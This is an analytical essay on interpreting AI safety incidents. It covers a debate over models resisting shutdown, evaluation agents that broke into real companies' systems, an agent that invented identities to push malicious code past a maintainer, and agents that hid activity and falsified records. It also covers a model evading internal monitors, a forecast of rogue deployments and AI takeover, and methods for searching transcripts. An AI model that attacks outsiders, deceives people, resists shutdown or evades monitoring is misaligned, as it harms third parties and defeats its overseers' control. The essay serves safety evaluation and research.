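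The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Palisade's researchers say they never claimed that the models had a drive to survive, and they also think most of the resistance came from the models trying to finish the task. They still object that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes a particular bad behaviour, and that finding one does little to explain when the behaviour will appear elsewhere. A long enough search can also turn up a prompt that produces bad behaviour, so it matters how hard the experimenter searched. Palisade's researchers say they found the resistance on roughly their second attempt.

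A critic commenting on the DeepMind post objected that avoiding shutdown helps with nearly any task, so the models may have followed exactly the reasoning that people worry about and merely given explicit orders more weight. A co-author replied that wanting to finish a particular task in a particular situation is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment is no evidence of the latter. The critic saw no real difference, because a model that thinks harder will notice that the same reason applies to more and more tasks. They therefore disagree about what will happen as models plan over longer periods, which an experiment with maths problems can't settle.

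Google DeepMind makes a convincing case against a survival drive in these models. Thorstad adds that the study covered only one task, with nothing harmful at stake, and that the results for most of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. But unclear instructions cannot be the whole explanation, since the same request eliminated resistance in GPT-5 while Grok 4 still resisted most of the time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda classify the behaviour as a risk of accidents, and reserve "misalignment" for a model that pursues its own agenda. If misalignment includes a tendency to use means that nobody intended, a model that regularly sabotages a shutdown to finish maths problems would qualify.

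### Anthropic's four incidents

The same question arose in 2026 over incidents with real victims. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment and added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

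In each test, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a flag, as on ExploitGym. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration. The prompt also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How it described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Entered an outside party's system after accidentally making its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
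| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | A simulation | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down | A replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |

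In July Anthropic judged the first three of these to be closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). The models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that those systems were simulated. The company was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. It now saw two recurring kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The misconfiguration was still real, but Anthropic had run new tests on the models, and the results differed for each one.

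During the run, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and it clearly labelled about 1% of the evidence as coming from real systems. When Anthropic showed each piece of that evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task changed how it interpreted what it saw.

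Anthropic then resampled Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the attack in about 45% of runs either way. If the model had attacked because it falsely believed the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Only a line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

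A reminder that it must not touch any system outside its task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing the model read, and in 40% when three of the model's own turns came after the reminder. This makes unclear instructions a contributing cause, but the model's own recent activity could outweigh even a clear instruction.

The case of the internal research model is the best argument for resampling. The model's decision to stop had looked like the most encouraging fact in July, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If every further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

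Even so, its false belief seems to have affected its behaviour more than Mythos 5's did. When Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, it stopped every time. When it was allowed to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it did so in every run shortly after its target disappeared. That permission would probably have prevented this incident, though the model also misread the evidence about its surroundings. In 75% of reruns of the period when it was examining them, it wrongly concluded that they were simulated.

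Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, so more evidence of this barely changed its behavior, but telling it that it lacked permission did. In unmodified reruns, it went on to interact with the company's system in about 69% of cases. Adding a company record showing that the business was years old left the rate almost unchanged at 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, nearly all of which was only reading, and a direct prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. Of the four incidents, this one looks the most like a case of unclear instructions. However, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns, and an agent should question this before attacking a company it knows is real.

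The case for a set-up error is strongest in the January incident. The early version of Opus 4.6 realised that its task had become impossible and tried to end it, but a second misconfiguration made the command fail. It tried seven more times, but then still broke into someone else's system, and it almost never considered that the owner might have nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others.

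### Comparing models and tracing the training

Anthropic compared models in simulated versions of the incidents. In a hacking task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and Sonnet 5 in 12%. All the models faced the same kind of faulty task, so the set-up alone cannot explain what Mythos 5 did.

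Anthropic's chart for a second set of tasks shows that the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its test environment at a rate of 70%, against 59% for Mythos 5, although the company describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do so. Some of the problem evidently predates Mythos 5.

Some evidence suggests that a habit learned in training could explain an attack like the one on Hugging Face. In a simplified imitation of that attack, none of the eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained towards reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This shows that reward hacking can lead to such an attack, but not that it caused any of the real ones.

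The search through Mythos 5's own training was less conclusive, and Anthropic found no single root cause. Milder biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 3% of training episodes and did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not steadily rewarding it. Anthropic did find that it would have helped to add more exercises that reward a model for behaving well, some of them for accepting that a task is impossible. It tested this by training a branch with more of these exercises from a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through training. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the branch averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the finished model's training, partly because it suspected that they made models lazy, and now calls that a mistake.

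The evidence from inside the models is weaker. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, which sometimes indicated that Mythos 5 registered the internet as real while writing that it was simulated. But these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive. Other AI models graded most of the experiments, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The assessment is unflattering to Anthropic, but it is still a developer's account of its own models. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, and METR has not yet reported.

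### Why 2 in 100,000 and 82% answer different questions

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000. The incidents involved six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company four times, so counting runs gives about 4 per 100,000. The 82% figure for Mythos 5 is roughly 20,000 times that rate, though both can be correct.

The low figure is how often a run in that collection ended in a break-in that Anthropic's first search found. The high figure is how often Mythos 5 does something severely harmful in a simulated task with no permitted solution, while an automated tester tries to draw out bad behaviour. The high figure does not come from rerunning the original misconfigured tests.

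The two are connected by a simple product:

rate of incidents = how often dangerous circumstances arise × how often the model causes harm in them

Suppose that harm followed in 82% of the runs that combined an impossible task with an open route to the internet. That combination would have to arise in about 5 runs per 100,000 to produce 4 harmful runs. If harm followed only 10% of the time, it would have to arise in about 40 runs per 100,000. Both cases produce the same low rate of harm, so we cannot conclude from the rate that the models were well behaved. The rate may be low mostly because tests seldom include that combination.

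The low figure also depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic eventually found seven harmful runs, and dividing these by all 481 million transcripts gives about 1.5 per 100 million. The problem looks thousands of times rarer by this measure only because most of those transcripts never gave a model a comparable opportunity.

The 82% figure is also not an estimate of how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic expects that the tester's efforts raised it, and does not know how often such conditions occur outside tests. In every harmful run, the model also correctly stated that at least part of its surroundings was fake. A developer deciding how securely to isolate its next hacking test should pay more attention to the 82%, because similar circumstances could arise again. Someone estimating how many incidents to expect next year needs to multiply the frequency of such conditions by the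 rate of harmful behavior under them, and so far nobody has a good estimate of that frequency.

### Reading intent into anecdotes

A year before these incidents, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AISI, 2025) warned that research on scheming was repeating a mistake from the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers tried to teach language to apes. They were thrilled when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. The trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and many of his signs looked like repeated requests for food.

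Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for relying too much on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models in terms of beliefs and desires that the results do not justify. One of their examples is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.

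A model that receives two conflicting orders may waver between them, which sounds sinister when one order is to switch itself off. A good control for a test of shutdown resistance would keep the conflict but remove the shutdown scenario. For example, it could instruct the model to recommend one dessert and give it information that another is better. The model might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

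Researchers who do this work accept much of the criticism, but they defend anecdotes as proof that something can happen. If a developer claims that its model always follows its rules, one transcript can refute that. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a single case cannot separate a tendency from random variation, just as one wrong line call does not show that a tennis player is a cheat. Both points are correct, and establishing how often a behavior occurs, or why, takes repeated trials with controls.

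The defenders concede less about describing models in terms of beliefs and desires. Deceiving someone means causing a belief that one does not share, so they doubt that anyone can study deception without attributing something like beliefs to a model. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about how he behaves at home. The defenders answer that users mostly deal with one role, the helpful assistant, and that its apparent beliefs and desires are worth studying whatever underlies them.

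Another objection is that the high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues reject this because the importance of a conclusion should not affect whether people judge it to be true. They are right about how to judge the evidence, but a developer can still take precautions against scheming when it considers scheming an unlikely explanation.

The warning against inferring a model's state of mind from a few transcripts applies to innocent explanations as well as to malice. Anthropic made such an inference in July when it wrote that Claude believed it was in a simulation. The September experiments were better evidence because they compared the model's behavior with and without a particular cue, and Anthropic says it trusts those comparisons more than any single rate.

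### Putting the results together

Test results often support different explanations, and likelihood ratios help to combine them. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds before a test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

The numbers here are invented. Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, that a model has a lasting disposition to harm outsiders in order to finish a task. In the first test, the model continues its attack despite strong signs that the target is real. The investigator judges this result five times as likely from a model with this disposition as from one without it. The odds become 5 to 9, a probability of 5/14, or about 36%.

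In the second test, the operator states clearly which systems are off limits, and the model stops in every run. The investigator judges this result a fifth as probable if the disposition exists as if it doesn't, a ratio of 0.2. The odds return to 1 to 9 and the probability to 10%. The investigator has still learned that signs of realism have little effect on this model but that it follows explicit limits, which is useful to whoever writes the next prompt.

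The hard part of updating an estimate with likelihood ratios is choosing the ratios. The second test's ratio has to account for the first test's result, since two tests that vary nearly the same cue should not both count in full. The explanations being compared must also be mutually exclusive, as "disposition" and "no disposition" are. "Misalignment" and "misconfiguration" are not, because an incident can involve both. Finding an open connection that only some models would misuse should barely change the estimate, because its ratio is close to 1.

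## Judging what the incident shows about dangerous capability

A single success can prove that a model is able to do something, whereas investigators can establish a disposition only by counting how often the model does it. If an agent has broken into a company's servers, it has that ability, regardless of why it did so. The incident shows that the system can do at least this much under these conditions, but the limit of its ability remains unknown, because the agent may have stopped when it reached its goal, run out of budget or never tried anything harder.

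Developers also judge a model's capability separately from its alignment. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of hacking ability entirely by what a model can do. The model must find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach that level, and it had no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. If both findings are right, Astra misbehaves less often than Sol but could do more damage when it does.

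### What weakens or strengthens the inference

How much an incident reveals about ability depends on the circumstances:

- Safeguards switched off. The event still shows what the model can do, but not what a customer could get the product to do. It remains relevant to anyone who worries about a thief copying the model or a user getting past its safeguards.
- Unusual access. An agent that starts inside a network, or comes across working credentials, hasn't shown that it could get in without them.
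- Luck. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way in, 10,000 runs have a 63% chance of at least one success. That is weak evidence about any single run, but an attacker who can pay for 10,000 runs does have the ability.
- Many agents at once. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and shared what they found, so the attack is evidence about a large group with a message board. One agent alone might have got nowhere.
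- Human help. If a person picked the target or corrected a mistake halfway through, the event is weaker evidence that the system can act alone.
- Barriers that held only by chance. A failed attack usually suggests limited ability, but much less so if it failed because one person happened to be suspicious.

The evidence of dangerous capability is stronger if the agent succeeds repeatedly, on a target where nobody planted a route for it to find, or with little computing power. AISI found in 2026 that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear, so an agent that succeeded with little could probably have done more with more.

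### The British tests of July 2026

AISI also had an incident, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them across 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July and found no resulting harm. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

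The incident is mixed evidence of ability. It showed that Mythos 5 could research the people behind a project and keep up a deception without anyone suggesting it, but not that it could get the code accepted. AISI doesn't find the failure very reassuring, because in several cases the model came close to succeeding and was stopped by human vigilance. A busier maintainer might have approved the change.

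The 10 runs are 8.2% of 122, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14%. That interval assumes that the runs were independent and alike, and they were neither. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3 to 21%. The models also differed a great deal, as AISI's counts show:

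| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned live actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5 to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5 to 14% |

The 8% is therefore an average over very different models, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

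Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns that the result is also not a failure rate for deployed products. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and the public cannot get the models in that form. The task was a hard hacking exercise, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but it did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet.

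As with Anthropic's 82% figure for Mythos 5, nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. The figures are more useful to another evaluator, who should expect about four of every twenty Mythos 5 runs in the same set-up to end in unsanctioned action against outsiders.

### Astra in simulation

AISI then built a test from what it had learned in earlier incidents. It ran GPT-6 Astra, before its release and with the hacking filters off, in a simulation with no access to live systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

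The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% does not show how much more willing the newer model is, because a completed attack takes both willingness and skill:

rate of completed attacks = how often the model tries × how often it succeeds when it tries

If, hypothetically, both models tried in 40% of runs, a rise in the success rate from about 16% to 73% would explain the whole difference. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often. But Astra frequently asked for permission first, which the older models never did. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated that as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

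These results don't refute OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned. OpenAI counted flags on internal coding tasks, while AISI designed its test around a failure that had already happened. A model can get better at everyday work and still get worse in the rare situations where it has a reason to attack someone.

AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. That possibility matters more for judging Astra's disposition than its ability, because a model that thinks nothing is at stake still needs the skill to carry out the attack. However, the developers Astra deceived were simulated, so we can't assume it would have deceived human ones.

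A test built to measure ability gives firmer evidence than either result. In December AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under those conditions is above about 78%. Its median successful run cost $168.

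Several of the weakening conditions applied here too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network and one important Windows protection was disabled. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the Centre also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

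Direct tests can also show the limits of a model's ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment on real software and hardware, found that Astra had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

### Precursor analysis

When an event hurts nobody, someone still has to estimate how close it came to disaster. For decades, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated how close events at nuclear plants came to core damage, which is damage to the reactor core from inadequate cooling. A review committee recommended in 1978 that the warning events that precede accidents be analysed, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis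 and Management* (2004) notes that the programme's main aim was to assess the risk from all operating plants together, rather than from each one individually.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method, which in outline works like this:

1. A contractor screens the event reports that plants must file and discards about 85% of them.
2. For a remaining event, such as a loss of outside power, an analyst sets its probability to 1, because it happened. The analyst also enters any equipment that had failed or was out of service into a computer model of that plant.
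3. The model contains the sequences of further failures that would have led to core damage. For each sequence, it multiplies the chances that the remaining barriers fail, given what has already happened, and it then combines the sequences into one probability.
4. The analyst allows for repairs that the crew could have made, checks how much the answer depends on uncertain assumptions, and sends the work for independent review.

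The result is a conditional probability of core damage. If equipment was merely broken for a while and nothing set off an emergency, the analyst instead calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that period. The analyst then compares either figure with fixed thresholds, which NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives as follows:

| Class of event | Probability of core damage, or increase in it |
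|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 |

The lowest threshold for events such as unplanned reactor shutdowns can be higher at some plants, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list.

During a storm at the Catawba plant in 1996, a transformer failed and a reactor lost outside power. The emergency generators started, but a breaker failed to close, leaving one emergency circuit without power for almost two and a half hours. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list is a set of faults at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, with a probability of 6 in 1,000.

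A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975 came much closer to damaging the core. Workers saved it using spare parts the warehouse wasn't required to stock and pumps that were tested less than safety equipment. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC estimated in 1982 that another fire disabling as much equipment would have a 39% chance of causing core damage. Someone who looked only at the outcome would have concluded that the plant's defences worked.

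The same calculation for an AI agent might look like this, with invented numbers. An agent has submitted malicious code to a widely used project, and three barriers remain. The maintainer misses the problem 20% of the time, automated scans miss what the maintainer missed 50% of the time, and users then fail to contain the damage 20% of the time:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02

The near miss had a 2% chance of turning severe. If 17 such events occurred, each with an independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one turned severe would be:

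1 − 0.98¹⁷ ≈ 0.29

If 17 incidents each have an independent 2% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is about 29%, even though each looks minor by itself. The chance that none does is about 71%, so 17 incidents without serious harm would be poor evidence that the 2% estimate was too high.

AISI counted 17 actions by Mythos 5 in July, but this formula doesn't apply to them because they came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent and varied in seriousness.

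### Where the method fails for AI

Failures in AI systems are often correlated. A company may use the same model to write code, review it and watch for misbehaviour, so one blind spot can make several barriers fail at once. If the three barriers in the example tended to fail in the same cases, the chance of a severe outcome could be as high as 20% instead of 2%. Nuclear analysts face this problem too, but they have detailed models of each plant and long experience of which parts fail together.

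Correlation between events has a different effect. If all 17 events are bound to turn out the same way, the chance of at least one severe outcome falls from 29% to 2%, but if one is severe, all 17 are. Events could be correlated like this if a company ran many copies of one model, all with the same fault.

Nobody knows how reliable the barriers are, either. Nuclear plants routinely test their safety equipment, and the NRC documented 138 precursors over one ten-year period. No comparable record exists of how often maintainers catch malicious code from an AI agent. If each of the three invented probabilities could be half or double the stated value, the answer could range from 0.25% to 16%. Any figure would also go out of date quickly, because a barrier that stops one generation of models may not stop the next. AISI warns that isolation and monitoring may become less reliable as models improve.

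Failures caused by a persistent agent also differ in kind from equipment failures such as a broken pump, because the agent searches for weak points, trying one route after another until one works. The NRC leaves security-related event reports out of its precursor programme, so its long experience provides little evidence about opponents that adapt.

A developer can still usefully list the barriers that stood between an incident and a disaster, and mark which ones anyone has tested. Comparing the final number with the NRC's thresholds would imply that the number is more precise than it is.

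### Ajeya Cotra's reading, and the replies

Ajeya Cotra was one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In the week the investigation's report appeared, she wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover starting inside an AI company. This was an intuitive estimate, and she gave it as her own opinion, not her employer's.

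Cotra based her view on how much had changed in half a year. In a typical reward hack from early 2026, one agent altered a test or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual agents. Some volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early, because the results would help the group. She thought another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to maintain a "rogue deployment", meaning copies of a model that keep running inside the company without the company's knowledge.

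She also expected that the most advanced agents would probably be able to set one up within six months, by late February 2027. Such a group could then recruit newer models and compromise the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed over more of its work and governments came to depend on its products. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months. Another replied that the six months applied only to setting up the group, which is the better reading of what she wrote.

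Cotra had read the transcripts, and her description of the agents' behavior is the best-supported part of her argument. Her claim of "more than halfway" is much harder to assess, because nobody knows how far away the end point is, and two observations six months apart can't establish a trend. In precursor analysis terms, she has laid out an accident sequence without assigning probabilities to most of the steps. She also thinks the agents could easily have hidden from human investigators if they had tried. That is plausible but untested, since the falsified records her team found were small and obvious.

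The critics see the attack as a normal problem in developing AI. John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, regards it as part of the trial and error of improving security skills, and no cause for panic. The Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast adds that some sceptics were unsurprised by the outcome, since people at OpenAI had turned off safeguards. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, calls the company's security practices "insufficient" and points out that even the most sophisticated agent does nothing until a human gives it an objective. One of Cotra's readers suggested that the agents were only trying very hard to finish a task, and that hiding information can help with that.

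The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", which also suggests a servant granting a wish in a way nobody wanted. This probably describes the July agents better than rebellion does, but it is compatible with Cotra's scenario, because agents that hide and cooperate to finish their tasks could set up a rogue deployment for the same reason.

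The critics are right that better isolation would probably have prevented the attack, but isolation does not reduce what the models can do. Their point about safeguards is a strong reason to doubt that a customer's chatbot will soon do the same thing. It is a weaker reply to Cotra, whose scenario takes place inside AI companies, where staff do run models with safeguards off.

AISI is a government body that sells no models, and it was disclosing its own mistakes. This makes a publicity stunt hard to believe, though Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected one. The underlying behaviour also went beyond one test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations at least some of the time.

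People who call these incidents growing pains also assume that testers learn from them in time. AISI's tests still allowed internet access when the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI admits that it had not reconsidered allowing that access quickly enough as models improved.

OpenAI has since tightened its isolation and begun monitoring every run in which an Astra model uses tools, with staff on call who can stop the run. These changes make Cotra's first step harder. But OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to. Researchers could safely test Cotra's forecast about ability by asking agents to set up and hide a deployment inside a sealed copy of a company's systems. Failure would be evidence against her timetable,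 but success wouldn't show whether agents would try this unasked.

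## Using AI tools to sift and summarise the evidence quickly

Judging an agent's motives or abilities requires reading the records, and a large incident produces more of them than people can read. The roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack often ran to many millions of tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). If they averaged only a million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 43 years to read them all. The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first let the agents process 40 million tokens a minute and had raised the limit to 400 million by the last visit.

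METR says that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. It also thinks that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes. The investigators could therefore either use AI to cover nearly all the evidence quickly but unreliably, or read very little of it carefully.

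### A workflow for searching transcripts

Investigators can divide the work between software, models and people like this:

1. Write down which records the search will cover, which it will leave out and who decided.
2. Use a cheap filter to remove records that are very unlikely to matter, and keep a note of the rule it applied.
3. Have a model search everything that remains for one kind of behaviour at a time. For each hit, it should give the exact place in the record, a short explanation and a rating.
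4. Rank the hits. People then read the top ones in full, a random sample of the lower ones, and a sample of the records that the model did not flag.
5. Use those samples to estimate how many flags are false and how many cases the search missed.
6. Write a summary in which every claim links to its record and says whether a person has checked it.

The METR and Redwood team did much of this. They ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, each for one thing, such as attempts to deceive people or to delete messages. For every stretch of transcript, Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries along with a random selection and wrote up what they found.

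The write-ups were shorter than the transcripts, which the investigators couldn't read in full, but they still came to well over a thousand pages. On their last visit, the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. A tight limit on each report's length, with links to the records, would probably have helped more than another sweep.

The wording of the question also affects what a sweep finds. An early sweep for deception missed the falsified entries in the transcripts. The team found them while following up that sweep's results, then added a separate sweep for tampering. The second sweep still missed falsifications by the agent that had founded the main message board.

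Sol's filters against hacking requests also hindered analysis of the records of a hack, until OpenAI gave the team access without the filters. An investigator should arrange such access before an emergency.

### Anthropic's two searches

A quick review can alert organisations early to intrusions they have missed. In its first review, Anthropic began reading its hacking-test transcripts on 23 July and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

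The AI agent that did the searching for that review missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing files for METR, and they included the fourth incident. Reading the retrieved transcripts more accurately would not have helped, because these were not among them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic says all four incidents were already known when this scan began, and that the scan only found them again. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, however, gives the impression that the scan uncovered them.

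A first stage searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed only 9.2 million, or about 1.9%, to Claude for review. This is a sensible way to save money, but if a model reached the internet without leaving a sign that the first stage recognised, Claude never saw the transcript.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is weak evidence that it works. A search that catches half of all cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, so the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only catch rates below about 47%. Anthropic also knew what those four incidents looked like when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find than incidents nobody had seen.

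### False flags and missed cases

Rare events make even an accurate search produce mostly false alarms. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a million transcripts contain 20 true cases, and a model catches 95% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- True cases found: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- False flags: 0.001 × 999,980 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flags that are true: 19 / 1,019 ≈ 1.9%

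At ten minutes each, reading all the flags would take about 170 hours, or a little over four working days for a team of five. A second model that kept 95% of the true cases and 5% of the false flags would leave about 18 true cases and 50 false flags, which one person could read in under two working days. The second model would miss another true case, and it would help much less if it made the same mistakes as the first.

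The missed cases are harder to count. In this example, one true case is hidden among nearly a million unflagged transcripts. If people read 3,000 of those at random, they have a 0.3% chance of finding it. If they find nothing, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 unflagged transcripts contain a case, which still allows for nearly 1,000 missed cases. A random sample of unflagged transcripts is therefore a poor test for very rare behaviour, and people should mostly read transcripts that the model came close to flagging.

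Random samples work much better for common things. On their second visit to OpenAI, the August investigators had about 285 transcripts and wanted to know how much of the attack they covered. They took 100 random messages from the agents' board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and an AI agent could trace only three of those to an author in the transcripts. OpenAI later searched harder and traced six. It also ran a larger test, which suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and it supplied a much fuller set.

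On the fuller set, the tracing agent connected 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection and found the exact action behind 93 of them. With one miss in 100, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. The first test needed only 15 relevant messages to reveal the gap, because the gap was so large. That test also showed that the AI tracer had missed half of what was there to find.

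A test that covers only easy cases can make a tool look more accurate than it is. METR checked its reconstructed action times by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster together, so most of the hidden times were easy to estimate, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. METR acknowledges this limitation and warns that some times near the start or end of a transcript could be wrong by hours.

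### What medical reviews can teach investigators

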